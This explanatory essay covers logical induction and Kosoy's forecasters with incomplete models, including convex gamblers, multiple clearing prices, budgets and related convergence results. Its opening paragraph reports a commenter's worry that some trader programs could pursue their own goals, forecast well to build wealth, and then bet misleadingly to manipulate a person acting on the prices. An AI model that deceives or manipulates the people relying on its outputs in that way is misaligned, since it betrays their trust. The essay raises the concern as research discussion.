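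A commenter on the post worries more about whether early prices can be trusted. Some traders' programs might pursue goals of their own and bet badly on purpose to influence a person who acts on the prices. The commenter therefore wouldn't trust an inductor's judgement at finite times, even after it had run long enough to account for every logical fact we know. The budgets limit what such a trader can lose in total, but it could still build up a fortune with good forecasts and then stake all of it on one misleading price. Giving simple traders more weight would help only if the manipulative ones were complicated.

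### One rational probability, or several?

Philosophers disagree about whether two people with the same evidence can rationally have different degrees of confidence in a claim. Those who say no believe that there is one rational probability for the twin prime conjecture, given what mathematicians now know.

The trading criterion doesn't determine this number, because it permits any price today. If the conjecture is undecidable, even its limit price can be 1 cent or 99 cents.

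Mathematicians sometimes agree on such probabilities, as with the chance of 1 in ln N that a large number N is prime. In these cases they have a long list of similar sentences with known answers, and they base their estimates on the proportion that are true. A famous conjecture belongs to many lists. It might be one of the conjectures that have survived extensive computer checks, and also one of those that mathematicians have failed to settle for a century. The proportion of true conjectures may differ between the two lists, and the criterion doesn't determine which list to use.

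Someone who believes in a single rational probability therefore has to defend a particular weighting of the traders, including a particular programming language. Without such a defence, it is more reasonable to accept that several probabilities are permissible for an isolated conjecture. A positive answer to Garrabrant's question wouldn't change this, because two limit distributions can each give every string at least a hundredth of the probability that the other gives it, and still give the same conjecture probabilities of 1% and 99%.

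## Choosing an inductor by convex minimisation

Even with a weight chosen for every trader, the forecast may not be unique, because the combined order can clear at several prices. Kosoy has described a class of bets that eases this problem, since their clearing forecasts are the lowest points of a single convex function. The idea comes from her extension of logical induction from sentences to observations of any kind.

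### Forecasters and gamblers

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces the list of proofs with an infinite sequence of observations, such as bits or sensor readings, and the market with a forecaster. After each observation, the forecaster outputs a probability distribution μ over all the infinite sequences that begin with the observations so far.

A gambler takes the place of a trader. Its bet is a function β(μ, x) of the current forecast μ and the sequence x that actually occurs. The bet must vary continuously with μ, but it can depend on earlier observations and forecasts in almost any way. The gambler's profit is

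β(μ, x) − (the average of β(μ, x′) over all sequences x′, weighted by μ)

The second term is the price of the bet. For example, if the forecast gives a 30% chance that the next bit is a 1, a bet that pays $1 in that case costs 30 cents. The gambler gains 70 cents if the bit is a 1 and loses 30 cents if it is a 0.

As with traders, every countable list of gamblers has a forecaster that dominates them all. Kosoy again combines the weighted and budgeted bets and takes a fixed point. This is a forecast μ that puts all its probability on sequences x where the combined bet β(μ, x) is as large as possible. At that forecast, the bet's price equals its largest possible payout, so it can't gain.

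Her weights fall much more slowly than those of the 2016 algorithm. The kth gambler has weight 1/k², and a budget of b dollars has weight 1/b³. If the hundredth gambler on the list never falls as much as $5 behind, it can therefore gain at most about $3.4 million after joining, compared with $10³² under the 2016 weights. However, she doesn't give an algorithm.

### Incomplete models

A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0, while a process too complicated for the forecaster to compute produces the odd-numbered bits. The forecaster may have no hypothesis that fits the whole sequence, although the even-numbered bits are trivial to predict.

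An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions. The one in this example describes only the trivial half, so it contains every distribution that assigns probability 1 to the even-numbered bits being 0, whatever it implies about the other bits. Averaging two such distributions gives another one, so the set is convex.

An incomplete model can also limit probabilities without fixing them. Kosoy's example is a sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2 but outputs a random value 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is observing.

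Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn even a very simple partial pattern. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a sequence by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. They used the mixture's own predictions to choose the odd-numbered bits. For infinitely many of the even-numbered bits, the mixture's probability for the correct value is below 1 by at least a fixed margin.

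An earlier post, *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, proposed learning such patterns with an adapted logical inductor. It argued that an agent in an arbitrarily complex environment could quickly learn a simple incomplete model and use it for long-term plans. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Kosoy's result, likewise emphasises that the environment can be more complex than the agent.

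### The convergence theorem

Kosoy's main theorem assumes a countable list of incomplete models and a rule for updating each one. After every possible history, the rule must give a convex set of distributions over what can still happen. If the truth satisfies the model, this set must, with probability 1, contain the true conditional distribution. A technical condition also requires that any limit of permitted distributions be permitted. When only finitely many observations are possible at each step, one can get such a rule by conditioning every distribution in the model on the history and adding the limits.

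By the theorem, a single forecaster works for every model on the list. If the true distribution belongs to one of the models, the distance between the forecast and the updated model goes to zero with probability 1. If it belongs to several, the forecast approaches all of them. This holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing whatever the models leave open.

The distance is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, or earth mover's distance. Two distributions are close if they give nearly the same expected value to every bounded quantity that changes little between similar sequences. For bits, Kosoy counts two futures as 1 apart if they differ in the next bit, 1/2 apart if they first differ in the one after, then 1/4, and so on. She restarts this scale after each observation, because otherwise any forecast that agreed with the past would eventually count as close to the truth.

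In the example with the zeros, the forecast probability that the next even-numbered bit is 0 approaches 1, as does the probability for the thousandth even-numbered bit from now. But the probability that *all* later even-numbered bits are 0 need not approach 1. On day n, a forecaster could predict that the pattern will hold for the next n bits and then give way to coin tosses, and its forecasts for any fixed distance ahead would still converge. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions covers such claims about the infinite future. Kosoy left open whether a version of her theorem does too.

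### Betting against a forecast outside the model

The gamblers in the proof are easiest to understand with one bit at a time. A distribution over one bit is a single number, the probability of a 1, and a convex set of such numbers is an interval. Suppose a sensor outputs a random bit 80% of the time and the real state of something unknown the other 20%. The probability of a 1 is between 40% and 60%. If the forecast is 70%, a gambler can sell a share in "the next bit is a 1" for 70 cents and gain at least 10 cents on average, whatever the sensor is observing.

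For longer sequences, the space of distributions has many dimensions, and a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space in two, replaces the endpoint of the interval. If a forecast is at a positive distance r from a convex set, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem some hyperplane separates the forecast from the set. This hyperplane corresponds to a bet whose expected value under every distribution in the set is higher than its price under the forecast.

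Kosoy's gambler has a tolerance ε and doesn't bet unless r is greater than ε. The size of its bet is at most r − ε, and if the truth satisfies the model, its expected gain is at least ½(r − ε)r. It therefore expects to gain at least a fraction ε/2 of the size of its bet. It also waits whenever the gap between its best and worst possible totals from earlier bets is more than $1. The proof then has four steps:

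1. Every bet is favourable by a fixed fraction of its size. So with probability 1, the gambler's losses stay limited, and its gains are unlimited if the sizes of its bets add up to infinity.
2. The forecaster dominates the gambler, so the gains are limited and the sizes must have a finite sum.
3. Eventually so little depends on the earlier bets that the gambler never has to wait, and the expected gain from each new bet shrinks to zero.
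4. That gain is at least ½(r − ε)r whenever r is above ε, so r can't keep exceeding ε by any fixed margin.

One such gambler for each model and each tolerance 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on forces the distance to zero.

### Several clearing prices with the same weights

The theorem doesn't select a forecast when several would work, and the weights may not either. For example, suppose one trader deals only in a sentence A and orders p − 0.5 shares at price p. It sells when the price is below 0.5 and buys when the price is above 0.5.

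| Price | Order | Gain if A is true | Gain if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Sells 0.5 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| $0.25 | Sells 0.25 | −$0.19 | +$0.06 |
| $0.50 | None | $0 | $0 |
| $0.75 | Buys 0.25 | +$0.06 | −$0.19 |
| $1 | Buys 0.5 | $0 | −$0.50 |

The trader can't gain at $0, 50 cents or $1, so all three prices clear the market. Prices must stay between $0 and $1, so the trader's order can't push them past either end. Changing the trader's weight multiplies its order by a constant and leaves the three prices unchanged. A market maker that tries $0 first will choose it every day, while Vovk and colleagues' Forecaster, which looks for a price where the order is zero, will choose 50 cents.

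Other traders would eventually drive the price of an undecidable sentence away from $0 and $1, but several prices may still be possible. For example, if the traders' combined order at price p is −(p − 0.1)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.9) shares, the market clears only at 10, 50 and 90 cents.

### Bets that follow the slope of a convex function

*On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, an informal note by Kosoy, restricts the gamblers instead. Take a function g that assigns a number to every forecast, and let the gambler's bet be minus its slope:

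G = −dg

The gambler is convex if g is a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. For a single sentence, the order at price p is −g′(p), so convexity means the order never increases as the price rises.

The trader that orders 0.8 − p shares is convex, with g(p) = ½(p − 0.8)². The trader that orders 0.3 − p shares is convex too. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, their functions add up to

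¼(p − 0.8)² + ⅛(p − 0.3)²

This is lowest at p = 19/30, the price at which their orders cancel. The trader that orders p − 0.5 shares has g(p) = −½(p − 0.5)², which is a hill instead of a bowl, highest at 50 cents and lowest at $0 and $1.

A weighted sum of convex functions is convex, so many convex gamblers together act as one. Their combined bet gains nothing at exactly those forecasts where the combined g is lowest:

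- The gain from an outcome x is the rate at which g falls as the forecast moves towards certainty of x. At a lowest point g doesn't fall in any direction, so no outcome brings a gain.
- If no outcome brings a gain, g doesn't fall in any direction from that forecast. For a convex function, this means that the forecast is a lowest point.

Between two lowest points a convex function is equally low, so the lowest points form a convex set.

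The note's argument for the first of these facts reverses an inequality. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the gain is *at least* g(μ) − g(δₓ), where δₓ is the forecast that is certain of x, but the note states that the gain is *at most* this much. For example, at 30 cents the trader that orders 0.8 − p shares buys half a share and gains 35 cents if A is true, while g(0.3) − g(1) is only 10.5 cents. The conclusion is still correct because it depends only on the slope of g at its lowest point.

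The corrected inequality also shows why convex gamblers suit incomplete models. Let g be zero on a model and positive outside it. If the truth satisfies the model, the gambler's expected gain is at least g(μ), which is positive whenever the forecast μ lies outside the model. The note suggests taking g to be a convex function of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance from the model. This distance has corners where the slope is undefined, so one would have to smooth it or allow a range of bets there. The note says only that such gamblers are "probably" in the convex class.

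Convex minimisation is attractive mainly because there are efficient methods for it, whereas the general fixed-point problem is often as hard as any in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast method. The convex methods follow the slope downhill instead of trying 10⁴⁰ tables of prices for 20 sentences. However, they are fast only relative to the number of probabilities in the full distribution, which is more than a million for the next 20 bits and doubles with each extra bit.

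### A range of clearing prices

Convexity rules out separate clearing prices like 10, 50 and 90 cents, but it can leave a whole range. As an illustration, suppose one trader orders max(0, 0.4 − p) shares, so that it buys below 40 cents, and another sells max(0, p − 0.6) shares, so that it sells above 60 cents. Their combined function is

g(p) = ½ max(0, 0.4 − p)² + ½ max(0, p − 0.6)²

Its graph has a flat bottom from 0.4 to 0.6, and every price in that range clears the market. These traders enforce the incomplete model of the noisy sensor, which doesn't favour any probability within its interval.

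Changing the weights has no effect on this range, because no trader wants to trade within it. When traders disagree, the weights determine a compromise. Suppose instead that the first trader bought below 60 cents and the second sold above 40. Their orders would cancel at 50 cents with equal weights, and at about 53 cents with twice as much weight on the buyer.

Kosoy made the point about convex sets in a comment on Garrabrant's proof that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. The trader that exploits the average in that proof buys when the price is near 75 cents and sells when it is near 25, so its order rises with the price, and the trader isn't convex.

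Her claim is about the forecasts for each history, and it doesn't always extend to whole sequences of forecasts. Suppose one trader buys a share at any price and another sells a share at any price. Every price clears the market, so the buyer might spend 40 cents in one market and 60 in another. If the traders have budgets, they may then place different orders in the two markets the next day. The average of two such forecasters can then fail to minimise the function for its own history. The note avoids this by ignoring any dependence on past forecasts.

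### Choosing one forecast from the range

The note doesn't offer a rule for choosing within the range, but convexity makes one easy to state. Take a second function that is strictly convex, meaning that it has no flat or straight parts, and choose the clearing forecast at which it is lowest. There is only one such forecast. With the squared distance from some reference price as the second function, the choice between 40 and 60 cents would be as follows:

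| Reference price | Price chosen |
|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Yesterday's price, if it was 45 cents | 45 cents |
| Yesterday's price, if it was 20 cents | 40 cents |
| An expert's estimate of 90 cents | 60 cents |

One natural generalisation of the first rule is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the traders allow. But the result depends on which sentences are on the list. Consider a series of ever stronger consistency statements, starting with A, "Peano arithmetic is consistent". If the first two are on the list and no trader constrains their probabilities, the three possible combinations of truth values get a third each, so A gets 67%. Adding the next statement makes four combinations and raises A to 75%. With nine such statements A would be at 90%, without any new information about arithmetic. A trader that sells as the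 price nears $1 would eventually stop the rise, but not at any particular value.

Staying as close as possible to yesterday's forecast seems a better rule, because prices then change only when they have to. But the first day's forecast can influence prices forever. Anyone who adopts this rule has to choose a starting forecast as well as the weights, and so still needs something very like a prior.

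### What the restriction excludes

With several sentences, convexity has a further requirement. A change in the price of B must affect the order for A exactly as the same change in the price of A affects the order for B. Otherwise the orders are not the slopes of any function. Many of the traders behind the guarantees of logical induction meet both requirements, but some do not:

| What the trader does | Convex? | Guarantee it enforces |
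|---|---|---|
| Buys A below 45 cents and sells it above 55 | Yes | Prices converge |
| Buys new theorems below 95 cents | Yes | Theorems get high prices on time |
| Buys A and "not A" in proportion to the gap between their total price and $1 | Yes | The two prices come to add up to $1 |
| Buys a liar sentence below 80 cents and sells it above | Yes | Its price approaches 80 cents |
| Trades a sentence only when its price is within a certain band | No | Calibration |
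| Buys "A costs more than 70 cents today" when A costs more than 70 cents | No | Introspection |

The calibration test fails because its weight rises from zero and then falls back as the price moves through the band. Kusum uses the same test. The loss is real. Suppose, for example, that on half of all days a new sentence costs 40 cents and 30% of such sentences are true, while on the other half it costs 60 cents and 70% are true. Suppose also that only the price distinguishes the two kinds of day.

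If sentences priced at 40 cents are true 30% of the time and those priced at 60 cents are true 70% of the time, the prices are too close to 50 cents. A trader who sells at 40 cents and buys at 60 gains 10 cents a share on average. A convex trader dealing in the day's sentence alone can't exploit these prices. If it orders x shares at 40 cents and y shares at 60, its average gain over one day at each price is 0.1(y − x) dollars, which is never positive because its order can't increase with the price. It could exploit prices that are too far from 50 cents, such as 30 and 70 cents for frequencies of 40% and 60%.

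### Budgets and logical sentences

The note combines many gamblers into one without accounting for their budgets. In both the 2016 algorithm and Kosoy's version, the budgeter scales a gambler's orders by a factor that depends on today's forecast. When the orders cover several sentences, the scaled orders are generally not the slopes of any function, even if the original orders were.

A cruder budgeter avoids this by deciding before today's forecast is set. It cancels today's bet if, at *some* possible forecast, the bet could lose more than the gambler has left. The bet is then either unchanged or zero, so it stays convex. If the gambler never falls more than $5 behind and can never lose more than $2 in a day, a budget of $7 never restricts it. But if the gambler's bets keep growing, there may be no budget large enough to leave them all unrestricted.

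With this change, the method carries over to logical sentences. The trading firm could list only efficient traders that have a fixed limit on the number of shares they trade each day and that place orders in a form that guarantees convexity. For example, a trader could trade a fixed combination of shares in amounts that fall as the combination's price rises. The market maker would then minimise a convex function of the prices instead of searching for a fixed point. The 2016 argument still shows that none of the listed traders exploits the resulting forecaster. But the forecaster might not be a logical inductor, because the definition covers all efficient traders.

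Such a market would not run in polynomial time either, because the trader that calculates the day's price in advance places a fixed order, which is convex.

### Later work with convex sets of hypotheses

Some learning problems are hard even when they involve convex sets. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a learner that chooses an action in each round. For each action, the true hypothesis permits a convex set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks one distribution from the set. The learner's regret is how far its total reward falls short of what someone who knew the hypothesis could guarantee.

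Kosoy and Pathak find a polynomial-time learner for a special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. Over T rounds, its regret grows roughly as √T, so 100 times as many rounds give roughly 10 times the regret. But they show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists for them unless P = NP. These results are about choosing actions, which is harder than forecasting, but they are a reason not to assume that convexity is enough for a polynomial-time method.

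Kusum reaches a guarantee like Kosoy's without gamblers. Her incomplete models give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is a 1. The forecaster is a version of Solomonoff's mixture whose hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult it. With dₜ for the distance between the forecast and the permitted interval at step t, she proves that

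2 × E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2

E is the expected value under any distribution that satisfies the bounds, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. If K + C were 100, for example, the average number of times the forecast missed its interval by more than 10 percentage points would be at most about 3,500. Kosoy's theorem doesn't give a figure of this kind.

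The proof compares the forecaster with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts but moves any that fall outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. The oracle allows the mixture to include this hypothesis, so the mixture's total log loss can exceed the hypothesis's by only a limited amount. On average, each forecast outside the interval uses up part of that amount.

No program can replace a reflective oracle exactly, and the oracle's answers need not be unique. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes every time, no every time, or by tossing a fair coin, so the probability of a 1 can be 1, 0 or 1/2. The market with the trader that orders p − 0.5 shares clears at the same three values. Kusum's theorem holds for any reflective oracle fixed at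 the start, so it doesn't determine which one to use.
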